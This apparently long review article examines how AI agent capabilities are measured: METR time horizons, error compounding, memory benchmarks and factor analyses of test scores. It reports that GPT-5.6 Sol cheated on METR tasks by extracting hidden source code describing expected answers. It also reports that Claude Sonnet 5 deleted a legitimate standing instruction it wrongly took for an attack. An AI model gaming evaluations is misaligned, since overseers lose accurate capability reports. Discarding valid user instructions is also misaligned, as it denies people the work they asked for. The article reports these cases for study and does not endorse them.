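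On 20 November 2026, METR researchers published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon of the best models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs good enough to use.

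A working week is far above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so the new figure depends on the new tasks, most of which have only estimated human times. The old suite had the same weakness at its upper end, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. Even critics of the methodology accept that horizons have grown very quickly, but the figure for any one model is much less certain.

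*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

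METR's own revision of its task suite had a similar effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

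The result can also depend on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating.

METR warns that a horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can replace several hours of an employee's work, because METR's test tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly involve software. Faisal describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. This is one investor's calculation,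 but even a much smaller gap would matter to somebody deciding what to delegate.

### Why length might require planning and memory

METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes more problems, which the agent can understand only if it remembers its earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a task as long just because it contains a lot of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one.

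Some tasks seem to need both memory and planning. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that crashes when two people save the same file. Its first fix stops the crash but makes saving slow. Its second makes saving fast again but occasionally loses data. Unless the agent retains the reason it abandoned the first fix, it may keep switching between the two. It also has to order its experiments sensibly, because some changes make later tests impossible to interpret.

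A long task may need less planning and working memory than its length suggests, because the length is based on how long people take. METR says that agents often write code in one go where a person would work through several versions. An agent that gets the code right the first time has no failed attempts to remember. Some tasks also take people hours because they depend on one difficult idea, and an agent that already knows the idea can finish in a few steps.

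Failures are just as ambiguous, because two agents could have the same horizon for different reasons. One might fail most four-hour tasks because it repeats old experiments, and the other because it doesn't know enough about databases. METR's standard measurement doesn't include reruns in which the agent is given an accurate log of previous attempts or an expert's plan, so it can't show that an agent with a longer horizon has a better memory or plans further ahead.

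### How small errors add up

A longer horizon doesn't even require a new ability, because a task with more steps also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. This falls to 50% when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If steps fail independently and any failure ends the task, an agent with 99% reliability per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. The second agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it could do tasks ten times as long. The length of tasks agents can complete could therefore grow exponentially through small gains in reliability, even if they plan no better.

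METR's data don't fit the model well, though it is useful for showing what small gains can do. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, which was then two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on one task in 64 and fail in all six on another one in 64, so only about 3% of tasks would have uniform results, compared with the two-thirds that METR found.

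Errors could still be independent within each run if the tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent's reliability per step were 99.9%, 99% and 95% on three 69-step tasks, it would complete them 93%, 50% and 3% of the time, which resembles GPT-5's thirds. METR's finding therefore rules out equal odds on tasks of equal length, but it doesn't show whether one error makes the next more likely. It does suggest that GPT-5's main problem was something about particular tasks that made it fail them every time, rather than random slips, which should spoil different tasks on different attempts.

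Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested independence more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. In November 2026 they gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If errors were independent, they would complete all 20 without a failure about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). They did so, without ever breaking earlier work, in 39% of attempts. The final code passed every test in 51% of attempts, a higher share because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes without being told about them. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 67%.

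The simple model's prediction is close, but its assumption of independence fails in two ways. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten failed another 16%. Independence would predict less than one chain of each kind. Agents were also more likely to fail a request after they had failed earlier ones, as these success rates show.

| Earlier failed requests | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
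|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| One | 93.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Two | 91.9% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Three or more | 78.1% | 61.1% | 81.0% |

Part of this pattern could arise because agents fail more often in harder projects. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on different versions of the code, the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the developers' own code than on code with an undetected mistake. They did nearly as well on code that an agent had written correctly, so the extra failures came from the mistakes rather than from building on an agent's work.

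The agents often failed to notice a mistake before building on it, which explains these failures better than forgetting does. Every request started a new conversation with a full specification, and the agent didn't know that it was working on a chain, so it had no earlier conversation to remember and no reason to plan for later requests. A single message saying that a request had failed, followed by one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. An evaluator who saw only that half the chains failed might wrongly conclude that the agents couldn't keep track of a long project.

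### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to remove planning from a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "house" is −5, the total after those two words is 7. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so Sinha and colleagues attribute any failure to execution.

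The first experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing out their steps. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been at most about 95.5%, clearly below its nearly perfect accuracy on the first turn.

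Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake couldn't by itself make a later answer count as wrong. That left two possible explanations for the decline: the growing length of the text, or the influence of the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, many models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm, though the largest models stayed almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history increased, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including in large models. Sinha and colleagues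 call this self-conditioning. Hu and Lewis saw something similar when Gemma 2 27B copied its own wrong answers in the n-back test.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reason isn't clear. Their training rewards them for solving the task, which might make them less likely to continue a pattern. But the experiment also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and deleting old history helped the other models.

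The last experiment put all the words in a single turn and measured the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models without written steps managed no more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

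In the simple error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A model this reliable at routine steps probably did not fail three-hour software tasks mainly through careless slips, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 failed the same tasks repeatedly. The comparison is loose, since a step in debugging is much harder than an addition. GPT-5 could also add the numbers in groups, so the task may not have required 2,176 steps in sequence.

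The experiment separates execution from planning better than it separates execution from memory. The model has to find the right number in the dictionary and update a running total, which is state tracking and arguably also working memory. When each turn gives the model one word, the previous total is already in the text, but a model that adds up a long list in one turn has to keep track of the total itself. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where an agent has many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

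### Whole projects and their parts

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes a test much closer to everyday office work. The test has 32 projects, collected from people with diverse backgrounds and set in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later parts of a project depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier parts, and a run can take thousands of steps. Programs check the final state of the simulated world, and other graders apply written criteria to the files the agent produced.

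In December 2026, the strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No agent completed an entire project with either harness. Full completion is a demanding standard because a project has an average of 195 scoring criteria. An agent that met each criterion 99% of the time, independently, would still complete only about 14% of projects. But a subtask score below 40% shows that these agents were far less reliable than that.

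Chua also ran some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria, and the agents did substantially better. The extra failures therefore come from doing the subtasks as part of a project, not from a missing skill or a stricter grader.

Several things change at once when a subtask becomes part of a project. Suppose an agent has to book a restaurant for a family reunion. If the booking is a standalone task, the agent might be told that 23 people are coming. If the agent is planning the whole reunion, it has to find the number of guests in its earlier work, and it may have counted wrongly. By then the context window may also be full of messages about hotels, or the harness may have replaced the guest list with a summary. The agent might even book the restaurant before the replies arrive, which would be a planning mistake.

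An evaluator could separate some of these explanations by correcting the agent's earlier work before each subtask while leaving its long history in place. If performance then matched performance on the isolated subtasks, inherited mistakes would explain the gap. If not, the evaluator could give the agent the same correct files with an empty context window to measure how much the long history lowers performance. Cuadron and Gupta's results make inherited mistakes a plausible explanation, but their agents began each request with a new conversation, so the results don't show the effect of a long history.

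The fuller harness raised the score by seven percentage points. Agents may improve quickly on tests like this. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports a November 2026 test from Replit, whose agents build software for its users. Agents built 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then tested the finished products in a browser. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the 544 test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Across three releases of one model family, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

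Here too, a strict score magnifies small differences. Each product has an average of 32 test plans, and an agent that passes each plan 98% of the time would pass all 32 about 52% of the time if failures were independent. The best result was somewhat higher, perhaps because failures tend to occur together in the same builds. An improvement from 3% to 53% may therefore reflect a much smaller change in how often an agent gets an individual feature right.

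Giving agents information they might have forgotten tests more directly how much memory contributes to these failures. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) had coding agents take over unfinished projects in November 2026. The agents received the project, its history of requests and a new request, and had to work out which requirements still applied. Six combinations of model and harness each attempted 37 tasks and delivered everything required in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When given a correct list of the current requirements, they succeeded in 18 attempts (8.11%).

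Working out the requirements was difficult, since none of the six combinations produced a fully correct list in a separate set of tests. But this difficulty explains only a small part of the failures to deliver the requested changes. Even with the correct list, only 9% of the projects passed the tests of the requested change, though 96% built successfully and 91% kept their existing features working. The agents still had to plan how to meet the requirements, and they may have done so badly, or they may not have been good enough programmers for these projects.

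## Tests of memory across long interactions

Chen's coding agents first had to work out a project's requirements from its history. Memory benchmarks concentrate on this step. The evaluator gives an agent a long history, then a question or task that depends on something in it. The scores are hard to compare because an agent can keep its history in several places, and engineers call all of them memory.

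### Where an agent keeps information

Suppose Priya tells the calendar agent in March that she has stopped working on Fridays. In June, a colleague asks to meet her late in the week.

If Priya's message is still in the context window, the engineering problem is to get the model to pick it out from thousands of others at a tolerable cost.

If the harness has replaced the message with a summary, a person or a program had to decide in March what the agent would need in June. If the summary leaves out the detail about Fridays, it can't be restored later unless the original text is stored elsewhere.

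An agent can store every word of a long interaction in files or a database, but it then has to recognise when to search them, and the search has to return the right passage. The search may also return an outdated note, such as one saying that Priya is free on Fridays.

The fourth possibility is to store the information in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A developer would have to train the model on Priya's new hours without disturbing anything else stored there, and train it again when she changed them. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, note that this kind of memory is still mostly confined to academic research and is typically less capable than commercial systems that store text.

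Products often combine these methods. AAIF's guide *Agent memory* lists conversation history, instruction files, searchable documents and saved workflows, and warns that they "solve different problems and fail in different ways".

### Questions about old conversations

The first widely used tests asked questions about long conversations. LoCoMo, from 2024, has conversations of roughly 9,000 tokens. LongMemEval, from 2025, has 500 questions and histories of 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), LongMemEval tests whether an agent can extract information, combine it across sessions, reason about time, notice updated facts and decline to answer when it doesn't know.

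A model with a 200,000-token window can read a whole LoCoMo conversation, or the shorter LongMemEval history, every time it answers. It can do well without a memory system, so a high score is weak evidence that a memory system works.

A direct question also gives the agent a cue, as in TriggerBench. *DolphinBench* (2026) therefore calls for tasks in which the agent has to "know to remember". It also proposes that every test item be one that an agent with perfect memory can solve and an agent without memory cannot.

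### MemoryAgentBench

Hu and colleagues built MemoryAgentBench to test four competencies with longer material. Its 2,071 questions cover histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. The harness splits each history into pieces of 512 or 4,096 tokens, sends them to the agent in order with a request to memorise each one, and asks the questions only after the last piece.

| Competency | What the agent reads | A test item |
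|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | A novel of more than 390,000 tokens | Given up to five earlier events, choose which of six events happens next |
| Test-time learning | Thousands of sentences from bank customers, each with a number for the type of request | Give the right number for a new sentence |
| Long-range understanding | A novel | Summarise the plot and characters in 1,000 to 1,200 words |
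| Selective forgetting | A numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones | Say where the spouse of a certain person died |

Six models had no memory system, and the harness dropped the oldest text when their context window was full. Each of the other agents combined GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, with one of 15 memory systems. Some of these systems search the stored text for passages that share words with the question (keyword search) or resemble it in meaning (embedding search). Some first build a graph or extract a set of facts. Three others, including MemGPT and MIRIX, let a model manage the memory or search it repeatedly.

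| Agent | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no memory system | 74 | 49 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no memory system | 49 | 49 | 46 | 25 |
| with keyword search | 61 | 45 | 36 | 26 |
| with HippoRAG-v2 (graph) | 65 | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| with MIRIX | 48 | 24 | 25 | 8 |
| with MemGPT | 34 | 41 | 22 | 16 |
| with Mem0 (extracted facts) | 33 | 21 | 21 | 10 |

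Scores are averages out of 100 and combine several kinds of marking. GPT-4o-mini scored 42 overall when it simply read the most recent 128,000 tokens, and none of the 15 systems raised that score. In Hu and colleagues' own results, only five of the 12 retrieval systems beat the model alone at accurate retrieval, although the researchers say that most did.

Some of the weakest systems were also handicapped by receiving text in larger pieces. To save time and money, the researchers gave Mem0, MIRIX and two others 4,096-token pieces on every task, while the rest got 512-token pieces on several tasks. On one document test, HippoRAG-v2's score fell from 76% to 49% when its pieces grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, though keyword search's score did not fall.

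The memory systems did badly at long-range understanding mainly because they gave the model little of the book. They normally returned ten passages, or about 40,000 tokens. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, Hu and colleagues gave each method the same amount of text. The bare model, keyword search and MIRIX all scored around 8 on summaries with about 4,000 tokens, and 38 to 40 with about 113,000.

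The test-time learning evaluation included a control to check that the agents needed the history. GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of sentences correctly when it had the labelled examples and 0.6% without them. Because the labels are arbitrary numbers, even a model that understood every sentence would fail without seeing which number went with which type. The control therefore shows that the agents used the examples, but not that they learned a new skill from them.

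Every system did poorly on selective forgetting when a question linked several facts, like the one about the spouse. GPT-5-mini got 28% right, and no other system got more than 7%. To show that such questions are solvable, Hu and colleagues cut the list to 6,000 tokens, and the reasoning model o4-mini got 80% right. With 32,000 tokens it got 14%, even though the whole list still fitted in its context window, so an agent can fail this test without losing any information.

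Two features of the test make it hard to attribute these failures to memory. The older fact in each contradictory pair is true in the real world and the newer one is false, so the model also has to ignore what it learned in training. The test also limited answers to 10 tokens, so GPT-4o had no room to write down the spouse's name before looking for the place of death. GPT-4o scored only 28% even with the short list. Testing with only the newest facts in the list would show how much of the difficulty comes from the contradictions.

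"Forgetting" is a misleading name, since an agent can keep both facts and still pass by choosing the one with the higher number. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) calls the same competency "conflict resolution", which fits better.

### When memory has to guide an action

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with tasks rather than questions. Each of its 701 tasks has several parts, and the agent does each part in a new session. In a shopping task, the agent might buy a 75-inch television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in another. In a travel planning task, a new member of a group might want a hotel with a better rating than Rebecca's, so the agent needs to know where Rebecca is staying.

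They tested one small OpenAI model with several kinds of memory. They call it GPT-5-mini in some places and GPT-5.1-mini in others. The table gives the share of tasks the model completed.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
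| GraphRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Letta (formerly MemGPT) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that near-perfect scores on tests like LoCoMo don't carry over to tasks in which memory has to guide action. The low scores on those tasks are weaker evidence about memory than their conclusion suggests, because the agents may have remembered enough but planned poorly. A travel task produces about 41,000 tokens of history, which fits easily in the context window, yet the agent that could read all of it completed no travel tasks. It satisfied 52% of the individual constraints, but each itinerary has 30 slots, and a single mistake fails the whole itinerary.

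The exception is web search, where the histories are about three times as long and keyword search raised the completion rate from 6% to 28%. MemoryAgentBench also found that plain keyword search was as good as most of the elaborate systems. The physics results vary the most, but there were only 20 physics tasks, so each one changes the score by five percentage points.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra, 2026) comes closer to meeting DolphinBench's rule. Its agents use tools to complete short jobs, some of which depend on a fact from an earlier job. An automatic check confirms that the fact doesn't leak into the later job. Agents without memory completed none of the dependent jobs, while GPT-4.1 and other models with memory completed 55% to 100%, depending on the conditions. The jobs were otherwise the same, so this gap is good evidence that memory made the difference.

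### The same model in a different harness

In MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini's overall score ranged from 19 to 42 depending on its memory system. Mishra found that changing how the memory worked could move task success by up to 60 points.

Vendors also report large differences, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Letta, which sells memory software for agents, compared five harnesses in its FrontierMemory test in October 2026, and the results "weren't even close", according to a headline that ClawBeat carried. Kumar (2026), writing for another vendor, Hatchery, reports in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that agents scored best on all the major memory benchmarks by searching their own unedited logs. This finding points in the same direction as the independent results for keyword search.

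Changes to a harness can also make an agent perform worse without affecting its memory. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and helper agents in stages, and retests agents on tasks they had already solved. Performance on earlier tasks fell by as much as 34.7% in one set, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed. An evaluator who saw only the drop in scores might conclude that the agent had forgotten how to do the tasks, when it may just have had more options to choose from.

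The choice of harness doesn't always affect performance much. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that, in earlier tests, these two specialised coding harnesses were probably no better than METR's own simpler ones. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent rarely needs information from a previous session, and a better memory system would help little.

Letta's Context-Bench V2 instead keeps Letta's harness fixed and compares models. It scores them separately on using existing memory and on writing and repairing it. In one scenario, an agent's memory contained three dated corrections about office orders when another complaint arrived. Claude Fable 5 wrote a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction. GLM-5.2 does well on coding benchmarks but was among the weakest at both writing memory and following it. The benchmark is private, and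 its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the models it ranks, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

### Five stages at which memory can fail

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), who built the AgingBench benchmark, point out that an agent's reliability can change while its model stays the same, because the agent keeps compressing, searching and revising what it has stored. If the calendar agent wrongly books Priya for a Friday, the mistake could have happened at any of five stages.

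| Stage | What went wrong | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saved no note, or a useless one | Tell the agent what to save, and change nothing else |
| Keeping | The harness deleted the note to make room | Ask the same questions about a history that fits and one that doesn't |
| Finding | The search returned other notes | Keep the stored text the same, and return more of it |
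| Updating | The note about her old hours was still there | Compare a store that replaces old facts with one that only adds new ones |
| Using | The agent read the right note and booked Friday anyway | Count only the runs in which the right note reached the model |

The clearest evidence about writing notes to memory comes from Continual-ARC, an experiment described in the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026). Agents running on GPT-6 Luna solved small grid puzzles, which returned later with new inputs. Wrong answers and requests for help used up a budget, so a useful note would reduce the budget used on the second visit. One harness loaded its notes on nearly all of 175 return visits, but they contained general advice and saved almost none of the budget. When the researchers told the agents to store one working program per puzzle, the notes saved 17% to 62% of the budget that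 learning could have saved.

MemoryAgentBench incidentally tests how well a model keeps earlier information. GPT-4o-mini, whose context window holds 128,000 tokens, answered 83% of questions about a 104,000-token collection of documents. It answered 64% when the collection grew to 197,000 tokens and the oldest part had to be dropped. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose window holds a million tokens, scored 87% both times. If the answers were spread evenly through the documents and GPT-4o-mini could use only the text still in its window, it should have scored about 54% on the larger collection. It probably knew some of the answers from training, which breaks DolphinBench's rule.

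The same benchmark tests finding information separately from writing and keeping it. Keyword search keeps all the original text, so writing and keeping can't cause errors. Its accuracy on the documents rose from 50% to 66% when it returned ten passages instead of two.

An agent that fails to update its memory can perform worse than one with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. In Mishra's experiments, embedding search handled changed facts unpredictably, with success rates from 30% to 95%. Stores that updated their contents with each new fact had success rates from 70% to 100%. Combining a store of facts with embedding search was worse than using the store alone, perhaps because the search retrieved outdated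 values.

Even when the search returned the correct new value, Mishra's agents acted on it only 55% of the time. This result separates failing to use the value from failing to find it, though an old value retrieved alongside the new one could still have caused some of the errors. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in debugging, where agents collected observations and then lost track of which ones should limit their next command. Its remedy is a second agent that decides when to remind the first.

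An agent can also find and understand an instruction but wrongly reject it, a failure that better search wouldn't prevent. In one of Letta's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 found a legitimate standing instruction in its own memory, decided that an attacker had planted it, and deleted it.

### How close this is to working memory

These tests resemble psychologists' tests of working memory in some ways. Old information interferes with new information in both, and Hu and colleagues cite research on interference in people to justify their fourth competency. MemoryArena and Mishra's test also require the agent to use information for a current goal, not just repeat it.

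Most of what the tests measure is closer to long-term memory than to working memory. He et al. treat the history within a single session as the agent's working memory, and they split their tasks into separate sessions so that this history wouldn't be enough to complete them. The limits also differ from those of human working memory, because an engineer can make a harness return 40 passages instead of ten, while a person can't decide to hold 40 items in mind instead of four.

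Hu and colleagues also use William James's distinction between immediate and enduring memory, which they match to test-time learning and long-range understanding. But their agents answer both kinds of question right after the last piece of text, so neither test measures whether memory endures.

The step most like working memory comes after the search, when the model has the relevant facts and must combine them. In the question about the spouse, it has to identify the spouse, remember the name and use it to find the place of death. GPT-4o scored 28% here and o4-mini 80% with a list short enough to read in full, so an evaluator can study this step without a long history or a memory system.

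## Correlations between test scores across many models

The tests described so far compare an agent's score with a standard or with its own score under other conditions. Researchers can also give the same tests to many models and see which scores rise and fall together. They can then check whether planning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with memory tests (convergent and discriminant evidence), and whether either kind predicts how well models do as agents better than a general score does (predictive evidence).

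Researchers have analysed large collections of test scores, but most of these cover knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they give only indirect evidence about planning and memory. They do show how hard it is to tell any two abilities apart in language models.

### How measurement error weakens a correlation

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest is noise from things like the choice of questions. As with tests of people, this noise lowers the correlation between two tests:

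expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the true correlation between planning and working memory is 0.8, and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The expected correlation between the scores is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. The abilities share 64% of their variation (0.8²), but an estimate based on the test scores would be only 27% (0.52²). With these reliabilities, two tests of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.65.

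Evaluators can estimate each test's reliability by rerunning it with new questions, then correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction doesn't remove errors that the two tests share, which can raise the correlation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a spatial working-memory test in which the model opens numbered boxes to find hidden tokens and shouldn't reopen boxes it knows are empty. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got a text description. If an evaluator gave models this test and a planning test, both as pictures, the scores could correlate because some models read pictures badly.

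### One general factor or several?

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

The software estimates the loadings from the scores alone. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that load on it, so a "reasoning factor" is an interpretation of a statistical pattern.

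Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) first applied factor analysis to a varied set of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used the scores of 29 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on 27 tasks, none of which was meant to test planning or memory. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation in scores. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

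Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models had more than one underlying ability. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language-modelling scores (−0.50), which a single general ability wouldn't explain.

Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three pass parallel analysis, a standard check that keeps only factors that explain more than one would expect from random data of the same size. Other rules keep more factors, and one recent analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. The number of abilities that a study reports therefore depends partly on its method.

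### Separating ability from model size

A dominant factor could mostly reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. Kearns (2026) tested this idea in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The scores came from 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

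Kearns combines two existing approaches. Ordinary factor analysis allows for measurement error in each test but ignores model size. Scaling laws, which computer scientists use to predict performance from size, allow for size but usually not for errors specific to one test. The "structured capabilities model" has both:

ability = weight × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loadings × abilities + error

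A model can be better or worse at something than its size predicts, and a badly worded test can lower the model's score without lowering its estimated ability.

The model also rescales the scores, because they can't go above 100% and guessing keeps them from falling much below a certain level. Apart from some constants, the formula is

rescaled score = ln[(score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)]

On puzzles with two options, where the guessing rate is 50%, a score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.4 and 99% becomes 3.9. Going from 90% to 99% therefore counts for more than going from 75% to 90%.

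Kearns fitted versions with and without each change. The table shows three of them. The last column gives RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit where lower is better.

| Scores rescaled | Size included | Shared variation explained by the largest factors | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The thesis concludes that the dominant factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, and that including size shows it to be illusory. The middle row counts against this conclusion, because the dominant factor had already split up once the scores were rescaled, before size was added to the model. Adding size hardly changed the factors, although it improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity.

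Model size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, but it doesn't account for everything the tests share. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size also differ in their training, and better training could raise many scores at once.

The third factor in the bottom row is the closest to working memory. It loads most strongly on puzzles that need several steps, including "Tracking shuffled objects", in which people repeatedly swap things and the model must say who ends up with what. In the version with neither change, the second factor groups similar puzzles. These groupings are some evidence that state tracking varies separately from general knowledge. But the third factor is mostly present in the largest models, so these puzzles may group together just because they were the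 hardest and only large models did well on them.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. Each prediction used the lowest 80% of scores on those puzzles to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method without measurement error and 3.56 for size alone. A model's other scores are evidently much more useful for prediction than its size. The structured model's lead over the rival could be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single set of puzzles.

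### Do agent benchmarks measure something different?

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, partly because its tests didn't cover agents. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed data from a newer leaderboard, taken on 6 July 2026. This leaderboard includes four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or long series of tool calls, and eight tests of areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and finding information in long texts. Of the 421 model configurations that qualified, 96 had scores on all twelve. Companies rarely publish the sizes of these models, so Zhu used their release dates instead.

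Scores on the tests were strongly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. The economic benchmarks didn't form their own factor, so this analysis gives no reason to treat agentic work as a separate ability.

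Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven tests. Three factors predicted the benchmarks slightly better than one general factor did, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. This advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods, which worked best. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. The three factors also predicted the eight other tests better. The scores seem to reflect more than one general ability, but the extra part isn't specific to agents.

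*APTBench* (2025) reports almost the opposite, with weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks. Both results could be right if the models it compared were similar in general ability. Height probably predicts basketball skill across all adults, but it predicts much less among professional players because nearly all of them are tall. Top models are also similar in general ability, so a general score may not help an evaluator much in choosing between them.

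### Does state tracking predict success as an agent?

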